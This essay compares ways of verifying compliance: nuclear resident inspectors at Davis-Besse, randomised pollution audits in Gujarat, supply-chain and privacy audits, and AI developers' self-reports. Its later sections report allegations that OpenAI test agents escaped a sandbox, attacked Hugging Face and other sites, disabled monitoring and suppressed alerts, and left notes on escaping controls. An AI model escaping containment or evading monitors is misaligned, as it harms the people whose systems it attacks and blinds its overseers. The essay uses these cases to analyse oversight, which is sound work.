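The NRC began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. They work for the government, so the company can't cut their pay or lay them off. They have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere a regular employee can, without waiting for permission. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Such a rule does little if nobody obeys it, and miners at Upper Big Branch were warned about inspectors despite a similar one. But an inspector who is there every day is harder to prepare for than one who visits twice a year.

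Resident inspectors don't answer to the plant's managers. An organisation chart in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* shows each plant's resident office under a branch of the regional office, which oversees several plants. The NRC has also long limited inspectors' time at one plant, typically to seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

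### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for that purpose, still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had failed, the water would have escaped through the hole.

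The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid so that control rods can enter the reactor. One nozzle had cracked, and the water leaking from it left boric acid on the steel.

There had been signs of a leak for years. The plant was losing water that its staff couldn't account for, and boric acid was clogging its air coolers. Workers cleaned the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. They blamed most of the clogging on a change to some valve pipes, but had to clean the coolers another 11 times after reversing the change. The resident inspectors and their supervisor knew about these signs, and for about three years the regional office often discussed them at its daily meeting.

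The senior resident inspector also learned in spring 2000 of boric acid on the reactor lid. GAO later published a picture of the rust and boric acid that he was shown. He didn't tell his supervisor or follow up. The NRC task force cites tests in which leaks from nozzles corroded steel by as much as four inches a year. At that rate, acid could get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the time between that spring and the discovery of the hole.

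He may not have realised how serious it was. The NRC and the industry generally believed that dry boric acid crystals did little damage, and the corrosion test results were not widely known among the agency's staff. Training for the plant's engineers described red or brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel, but some of them still didn't understand what the colour meant.

The company's internal checks were no better. Its quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid in 2000, although workers had left some of the acid behind. They had relied on a written report and hadn't looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes. A separate group of safety engineers had found weaknesses in how the plant handled leaks, but the company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality department.

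In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks around its nozzles, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until its next planned shutdown in the spring. The NRC prepared an order to close the reactor, but after the company gave it more information, they agreed to a shutdown on February 16, 2002. In a 2006 deferred prosecution agreement, the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while trying to persuade it that the plant was safe to keep running. The company agreed to pay $28 million.

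The misleading statements are an important but partial excuse for the NRC, because they came in late 2001, well after the inspector learned about the deposits. If he had reported the deposits, officials at headquarters could have compared his report with the company's account. The inspections that the NRC had demanded led to the discovery. They revealed cracked nozzles, and while workers were repairing one, it tipped to the side because the steel that should have held it in place was gone.

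### Does daily contact make inspectors too lenient?

An inspector who spends years at a plant gets to know its staff and may find it hard to accuse them of carelessness. The inspector may also come to share their idea of what is normal. Having to clean the air coolers looks like a problem the first time, but may look routine by the tenth. Regulatory capture is the broader term for what happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates.

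Inspectors also depend on the company for information, which is a separate danger. A resident inspector can see only a small part of a nuclear plant in a day and often has to ask the staff where to look. If the staff are wrong, even a very suspicious inspector may be wrong too. This dependence explains what happened at Davis-Besse at least as well as sympathy does. The NRC task force found that the agency hadn't sufficiently questioned the plant's assumptions about where its leaks came from, and had accepted the industry's view of nozzle cracks without checking some key assumptions.

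Working off-site wasn't much protection either. Officials at the NRC's regional office and headquarters considered Davis-Besse a "good performer". The regional office had several more troubled plants to worry about and paid it less attention. In the case of the Boeing 787, a former FAA engineer told Congress that a colleague had wanted a steel container around the aircraft's lithium batteries in case they caught fire. FAA managers didn't support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's certification unit, which decided that the batteries didn't need one. In 2013, after batteries burned or smoked on two aircraft, the FAA required the container.

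This is one former employee's account, but many of his colleagues had similar complaints. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the FAA's safety organisation replied, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the complaints were often about senior managers giving in to industry, rather than engineers becoming too friendly with Boeing.

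### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Most of what we know about these arrangements comes from investigations of disasters, which makes the arrangements look worse than they are. Congress doesn't hold an inquiry when a resident inspector notices a leak and the plant repairs it the same week. Supporters of delegation can point out that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, although that figure leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines.

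The case for a direct line to the regulator is fairly strong. At Boeing, several people had relevant information but no good way to take it to the FAA. People inside the regulator also have to pass information on, though. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse could have called his supervisor at any time, and the FAA's test pilots could have told their colleagues about the new version of MCAS. Requiring inspectors to write down certain warning signs and send them to someone who compares them across months would be more useful than encouraging them in general terms to speak up.

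There is also good reason to send in outside specialists with a specific job. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen the symptoms for years, but only an examination of the nozzles revealed the cause. The specialists need to look at the equipment themselves, since the company's auditors praised the cleaning of a reactor lid they hadn't seen. They also need to arrive before the company commits to a design. FAA unions warned in 2017 that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that by then the aircraft could be carrying passengers.

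Moving inspectors regularly is a sensible precaution, but neither case is much evidence of whether it works. An inspector who is new to a plant could also miss gradual changes, unless their predecessor kept good notes. Davis-Besse's own engineers changed jobs so often that different people examined the lid at successive shutdowns, which made it harder to notice that the deposits were getting worse.

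Government employment protects an inspector from company pressure, but the Davis-Besse inspector was already a government employee. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* lists 51 recommendations from the agency's review, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC also reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant before deciding in 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the incident.

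## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

Many private auditors have reason to fear being replaced if they find a problem, because the companies they check usually choose them, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse missed a dangerous leak, but he had no reason to fear that the plant would replace him for finding it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors working in the usual way falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work, the figure was about 5%.

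### Why an auditor might pass a bad client

Suppose an auditing firm makes $20,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep the work for five years. If it reports that the factory breaks the pollution limit, the factory will hire someone else and the firm will lose $100,000. If it hides the violation, the regulator may find out and take away its licence, which is worth $2 million. Lying is profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. If the regulator assigns the auditors instead, the factory can't replace the firm for reporting a violation, so even a small chance of losing the licence makes honesty the better choice.

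Even auditors who start out honest can become lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Companies that break the rules will look for lenient auditors, and strict auditors will lose business until they relax their standards or close. Clients also push down the price, and an auditor who has already decided what to report can save money by not measuring anything.

The market could in theory correct this. If banks and customers trusted only strict auditors, a company with nothing to hide would pay more for one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat. But they also cite a comparison of a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

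### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after farmers sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie helped to fund the experiment.) Each year, highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. For example, an auditing firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

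Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Given this gap, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed audit and left 240 under the old system. At the reformed plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000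 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. They found 56% of these within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85%. At plants under the reformed system, the gap was about 5 percentage points, compared with 29 under the old one.

The auditors' numbers also looked invented. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for particulates (soot and dust from boilers) were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings were. An auditor making up a figure would want one that was legal but not suspiciously low. Even at the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

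Advance notice probably doesn't explain most of the gap between what the auditors and the colleges found. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, as Carnival's ships did. The colleges came unannounced, so they might have found more pollution even if every auditor was honest. But auditors also arranged their visits in advance at the reformed plants, where the gap nearly disappeared.

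The same auditing firms reported more truthfully when they had less to lose by it, so the reforms did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Across the two years, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the reformed plants than at other plants.

### Did the plants pollute less?

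About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution at the reformed plants was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

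The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had poor records and other samples from them were also very dirty.

More surprisingly, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but often not enough to meet the limit, and plants slightly over it changed little. The regulator's enforcement habits explain this fairly well. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases, so a plant just over the limit risked little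 if an auditor reported its pollution honestly.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which of the reforms mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because every reformed plant got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone, and the auditing firm in the earlier example shows why. If the regulator assigns the firm but has only a 1% chance of catching a lie, a factory can still get a false report for a bribe of just over $20,000. If rechecks raise the chance to 20%, the bribe must exceed $400,000. But without random assignment, auditors would still compete to seem lenient, even with rechecks. Higher pay without rechecks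 or random assignment would mostly give dishonest auditors more money.

Some evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports had been falling at the reformed plants, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus started at every reformed plant at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

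Gujarat adopted part of the package. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but it needed the High Court's permission to change the system. Random assignment and the fixed fee began in January 2015. According to 3ie, the on-site rechecks still hadn't started in 2019, and officials were reading the audit reports instead. They can find missing pages that way, but not invented measurements. We therefore can't tell from the published results how well Gujarat's actual system works.

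India has since introduced national rules that require random assignment and bar auditors with ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs repeat audits by regulators and a common fund for fees. These additions would bring the rules much closer to what the researchers tested.

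### Auditors in global supply chains

Many multinational companies require their suppliers to follow codes on child labour, wages and fire safety, and rely on private auditors to check. The auditors can miss a lot. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked for the traits of auditors who find more violations. They studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time, so a factory that was always dangerous wouldn't distort the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

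Audits recorded 8% fewer violations, or about 0.6 fewer per audit, when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next, so the 4% difference is some evidence that familiarity makes auditors less alert or more forgiving.

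Teams with more training recorded slightly more violations, about one more for every seven additional courses taken by the team's most highly trained member. Experience also increased the number recorded, though by less with each additional year, and a graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male ones, and mixed teams 7% more, possibly because most of the factory workers were women, who, according to auditors interviewed for the study, spoke more openly to other women.

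Nobody rechecked these audits, so we don't know whether the teams that listed more problems were more accurate. Some may just have been stricter about borderline problems. The auditing company also didn't choose at random who would pay, though managers told the researchers that buyers usually decided this without considering the factory's record. The effect of payment may be modest because a factory that has to pay for an audit its customer demands has less power over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat that could hire a different auditor.

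### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The order required a comprehensive privacy programme and an outside assessment of it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, according to the Daily Herald, although the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. Facebook (2013) described the first assessment as fifteen weeks of intense work at its headquarters, with more than 65 meetings.

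From 2014 to 2016, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica improperly collected data on an estimated 87 million Facebook users, according to *FOIA Cases* by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC used freedom of information requests to obtain PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy controls. The assessment covering the two years to February 2017 concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018). Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed* points out that Facebook already knew about the misuse by then.

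PwC ran tests, but Facebook largely decided what it could test. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covers the two years to February 2015, says the firm examined "Management's Assertion", a statement in which Facebook described its privacy programme and said that it worked. PwC judged the programme by criteria specific to Facebook. It could therefore do careful work and still miss whatever Facebook had left out of that statement.

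The tests could also be superficial. In MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, a congressional staffer said the tests checked whether new employees had attended training, but not whether they then followed the rules. PwC gave Google's privacy programme a favourable report in 2012, but the FTC took action over Google's tracking of users of Apple's Safari browser only after the Wall Street Journal exposed it.

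An assessor paid by the government rather than Facebook would probably have reached a similar conclusion to PwC's if it had tested the same controls against the same criteria, though Facebook's power to choose its assessor may have made PwC less inquisitive. David Vladeck, a former FTC official, told MLex that the agency would probably write such orders differently now.

When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the rules for the company's assessor. Under the new order, announced in FTC (2019), the assessor must gather its own facts, take its own samples and run its own tests, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one. The scope of the assessor's work and the power to dismiss it probably matter more than who pays the fee.

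### Overseeing auditors after Enron

Financial auditing is the best-known case of clients paying their auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning large consulting fees from Enron, and Andersen staff destroyed documents while Enron was coming under investigation.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Companies still hire and pay their auditors, but the board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly,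 but Congress didn't adopt this.

The board makes an auditor who goes easy on a client more likely to be caught, much as the colleges did in Gujarat, but auditors still have a reason to keep their clients happy. Duflo and colleagues wrote eleven years later that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors and urgent work on other ways to pay them.

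### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | What encourages honesty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Reputation and the fear of losing a licence | The client can switch to a more lenient verifier |
| A pooled levy on the industry | No single company controls the verifier's income | Guaranteed work gives little reason to be thorough |
| An insurer | The insurer pays if something goes wrong | The insurer has no stake in harm it doesn't cover |
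| The state | The verifier has no customers to please | Budgets, staffing and political pressure |

A pooled levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, though the pool there was money raised for the research. Companies may resist a permanent levy. Whoever runs the pool also has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skip measurements again. Under random assignment, an auditor who has just learned how a complicated business works may never go back. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such businesses for longer than a year, but the supply-chain study found that returning auditors recorded fewer violations.

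Insurers have good reason to want the truth about a customer, but only for losses up to the policy limit. Suppose an accident would cause $2 billion of damage, of which the insurer would pay $100 million, and a thorough inspection would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the inspection would save the insurer $500,000 a year and everyone combined, including the insurer, $10 million. If it cost $1 million, it would clearly be worth doing, but the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurers can also exclude a risk altogether, which leaves them no reason to check it.

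State inspectors avoid these problems, but Gujarat turned to private auditors because state inspections weren't working. Its regulator had too few staff for the roughly 20,000 plants it was responsible for. The researchers also studied more frequent state inspections there. In a grant summary published by Grantome, they describe the gains as costly, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up.

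These models can be mixed, with one party choosing the verifier and another paying. Under Gujarat's newer system, software picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee. Companies also pay settlement monitors, but prosecutors make the final choice. Such arrangements limit the company's influence but don't remove it, as Carnival's disputes with its monitor showed.

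## How far can AI developers' own safety reports be relied on?

Few AI developers have an independent verifier, so the public mostly learns whether a developer kept its promises from what the developer itself publishes. These reports are fairly good evidence of the problems they describe, because a company has little reason to invent bad news, but they are poor evidence that nothing else went wrong.

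In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over its testing of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The state says OpenAI admitted to officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when the victim told it, so even a completely honest report before then would have left the incident out.

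### Which promises can an outsider check?

Promises to produce something by a certain date are the easiest to check. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings, KION reported. Anyone could see whether a report came out, and one did. But OpenAI set no deadline, promising the report only "once the review is complete", so even a delay of several years would not have broken the promise.

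A promise to test a model before release is a little harder to verify. Developers have promised the White House, for example, that their own staff and outsiders will "red-team" new models, or attack them to find flaws. If a developer publishes the dates of the tests and the release, an outsider can check that the tests came first. It is much harder to tell whether the tests were any good. A developer could truthfully use the term "external red-teaming" for an afternoon's work by one consultant or for three months' work by a large team.

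Some promises concern a control that must always work, such as monitoring agents during experiments. If a developer's monitoring fails in 1% of its test runs, an outsider who examines 60 runs at random has about a 55% chance of missing every failure. The same size of sample would have had about a 95% chance of catching the pipeline operator that skipped X-rays on 5% of its welds. Monitoring failures can also be harder to spot in the records. A skipped X-ray leaves a film missing, but an empty log of alerts could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was off. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to KSL.

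Promises that depend on a judgement, such as a promise to have "adequate safeguards", are the hardest to check. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would test agents in "more isolated" environments and invest "significantly more" in stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Adding one firewall would be enough to make an environment "more isolated". A developer could instead promise that no test agent will have any route to the internet, and that staff will investigate every alert within an hour. An outsider with access to the logs could show that either promise had been broken. But a developer can keep a precise promise without achieving its purpose. PG&E met a precise mileage target by clearing trees where fires were less likely, and a developer could investigate every alert within an hour but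 do so poorly.

A legally binding promise can also be very hard to check. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions from OpenAI over its plan to restructure, including a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware. It considers the most important one to be the requirement that the new corporation's directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI can't drop this requirement as easily as a promise in a blog post, but verifying it would mean finding out what the directors were thinking about. Board minutes would help, although directors who expect an official to read the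 minutes will be careful about what goes into them.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing, security and openness, which they said they would keep until regulations on the same issues took effect. The first seven companies signed in July 2023, and their commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have released a new model that its commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House extended the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House didn't set up any way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

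Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence in what the companies had published. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Three questions were about protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The questions were whether each company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

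A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, partly so that each company would control its own score. They searched by hand and then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

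A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the promises were to do something, not to publish evidence of it. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that some of the companies largely don't develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. The exception is the commitment to report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests. If a company has released a model covered by that commitment without publishing a report, the missing report is good evidence that it broke its promise.

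A high score also doesn't prove that a company kept its promises, because the score is based on the company's own documents. One of the questions was whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a company could publish a convincing account of its team even if managers routinely overrule it. OpenAI's top score therefore doesn't contradict California's allegations. The score also covers documents only up to 2024, while the lawsuit concerns how OpenAI ran its tests in 2026.

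The study is better evidence of how little the public could check. Most of the companies had signed more than a year before the cut-off, yet on average almost half of what they had promised lacked adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suggest that each company report publicly on its actions six months after signing. These reports would still be the companies' own accounts, but they would give outsiders specific statements to investigate.

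### What system cards leave out

Developers often use a system card to publish the kind of report the White House asked for. Under the commitment on public reporting, it should cover a model's capabilities and limitations, the uses the model is and isn't suited to, the results of safety tests, risks to society, and the adversarial testing behind the decision to release the model. A specialist can learn a lot from this and may notice, for example, if a model did alarmingly well on a hacking test but got a low risk rating. But the developer chooses which results to publish and what conclusions to draw from them. PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy programme had a similar problem, because it judged the programme against Facebook's own description of it.

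In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5, 2026, OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given any model that rating. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires for a "high" rating, and so might have broken California's new AI safety law, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026).

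OpenAI said it believed it had complied. According to Fortune (2026), the company said a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. Officials told Fortune they couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it both wrote the promise and decided what the promise required, in a report on a model it was releasing. Carnival had a monitor who could object when it tried to redefine its worst audit findings, whereas OpenAI had none. OpenAI could also have rewritten the framework, which is its own policy. Still, the safety report was useful because it made both the rating and OpenAI's reading of the framework public, so a critic could challenge them within a week.

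Timing is a more basic limitation, because a system card normally comes out with the finished model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models that OpenAI was still testing, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting on models. There can be a sensible reason for this, since testers may have to switch off safeguards to find out the worst a model can do. But a model without its safeguards may be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get, and the system card comes too late to warn anyone about the experiment.

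### The attack OpenAI didn't notice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. KSL reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. About 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

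OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, only days later, that it had lost control. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own products were responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and has since published a technical report. Outside investigators have also examined the attack.

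In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they have done. By its own account, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until Hugging Face got in touch, so a bigger reward for confessing wouldn't have produced an earlier report. The remedy in such cases is better monitoring. OpenAI was also lucky that its agents attacked a technology company that could spot them, since the owner of a small website might never have noticed.

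The July announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI would volunteer an incident nobody else had discovered, because the victim and the FBI already knew about the attack. OpenAI's October report that agents could disable monitoring is better evidence. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that themselves, and it was embarrassing for a company that had promised robust monitoring. But OpenAI was already under investigation and might have expected the information to come out anyway.

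There may have been earlier warnings. The attorneys general quote an account of an agent that left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping the company's controls. They also cite earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI did know in June that its agents were reaching other people's computers, it had time to close the sandbox before July, though warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight and a company that runs a huge number of tests will see many odd results that come to nothing.

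California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. As KQED explains, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty?

The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists others from the state's complaint, including incidents at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another, agents gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI, including its store of passwords and keys. The company has also told dozens of outside organisations that its agents had broken into their computers. The state says some of these agents reached employee records containing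 names, birth dates and addresses.

OpenAI seems to have reported more than 80 incidents to an official with subpoena power but only 27 to the public, which looks bad, though the two numbers may not count the same thing. Rijo points out that Bonta's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", whereas the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. Some of the rest may have been trivial, such as an agent that left its sandbox and did nothing. OpenAI may also have still been investigating some cases when it gave the state its total. The victims of incidents missing from the public count may have known about them anyway.

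Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the larger number either. IBTimes UK stresses that the 80 cases were reported by the company itself and are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The true total could be higher, since OpenAI can count only the incidents it has noticed or heard about. The total also means little without the number of tests, because losing control 80 times in a thousand tests would be much more alarming than 80 times in ten million. Even so, one serious attack could matter more than either rate.

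A full list of incidents would let an outsider estimate how many the company had missed. Suppose victims independently discover 20 incidents, and 15 of them are on the company's list. The list then seems to include about three-quarters of all incidents, so if it has 80 entries, the true total is probably around 107. This would tend to be an underestimate, because victims and the company are both more likely to notice a noisy attack than a quiet one, which makes the list look more complete than it is. Even so, the public could roughly check the list without trusting the company's account of its own monitoring. They couldn't do this if the company published only a total, because nobody could tell which incidents it included.

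### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the company whose board it appoints. According to Rijo, the state notes that the Foundation is responsible for overseeing the company's safety practices, so OpenAI's internal overseer is a defendant. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the concessions OpenAI made in 2025.

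California's case against OpenAI depends heavily on the difference between what the company said and what it allegedly did. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. It alleges that the sandbox was flawed and exploitable, that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for.

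No court has ruled on these allegations, and the state makes them "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts that their client doesn't know directly. But the legal approach could give a voluntary promise some force. The state argues that even if nothing obliged OpenAI to promise constant oversight, the company couldn't mislead people about it. The argument works best against specific assurances. A few hours in which nobody was watching the agents would disprove "constant oversight", while a court would have much more trouble deciding whether a company had put "safety first".

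The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30. The state says OpenAI has responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. The state sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena, which isn't long to collect and review the records of dozens of incidents. But OpenAI had already counted them, and a basic table of dates and affected systems shouldn't take that long. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other.

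California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged harm and give up any profits it made from unlawful practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force the company to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is little for a company that received $40 billion from a single investor in 2025. If it instead counted a violation by both defendants for each person OpenAI had misled, the penalty for a million people would be $5 billion. An order on monitoring could matter more than a $400,000 penalty, because OpenAI would have to answer to a judge for a control it had previously defined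 itself. Someone would still have to check that the monitoring worked, as Alsup found with PG&E's tree clearing.

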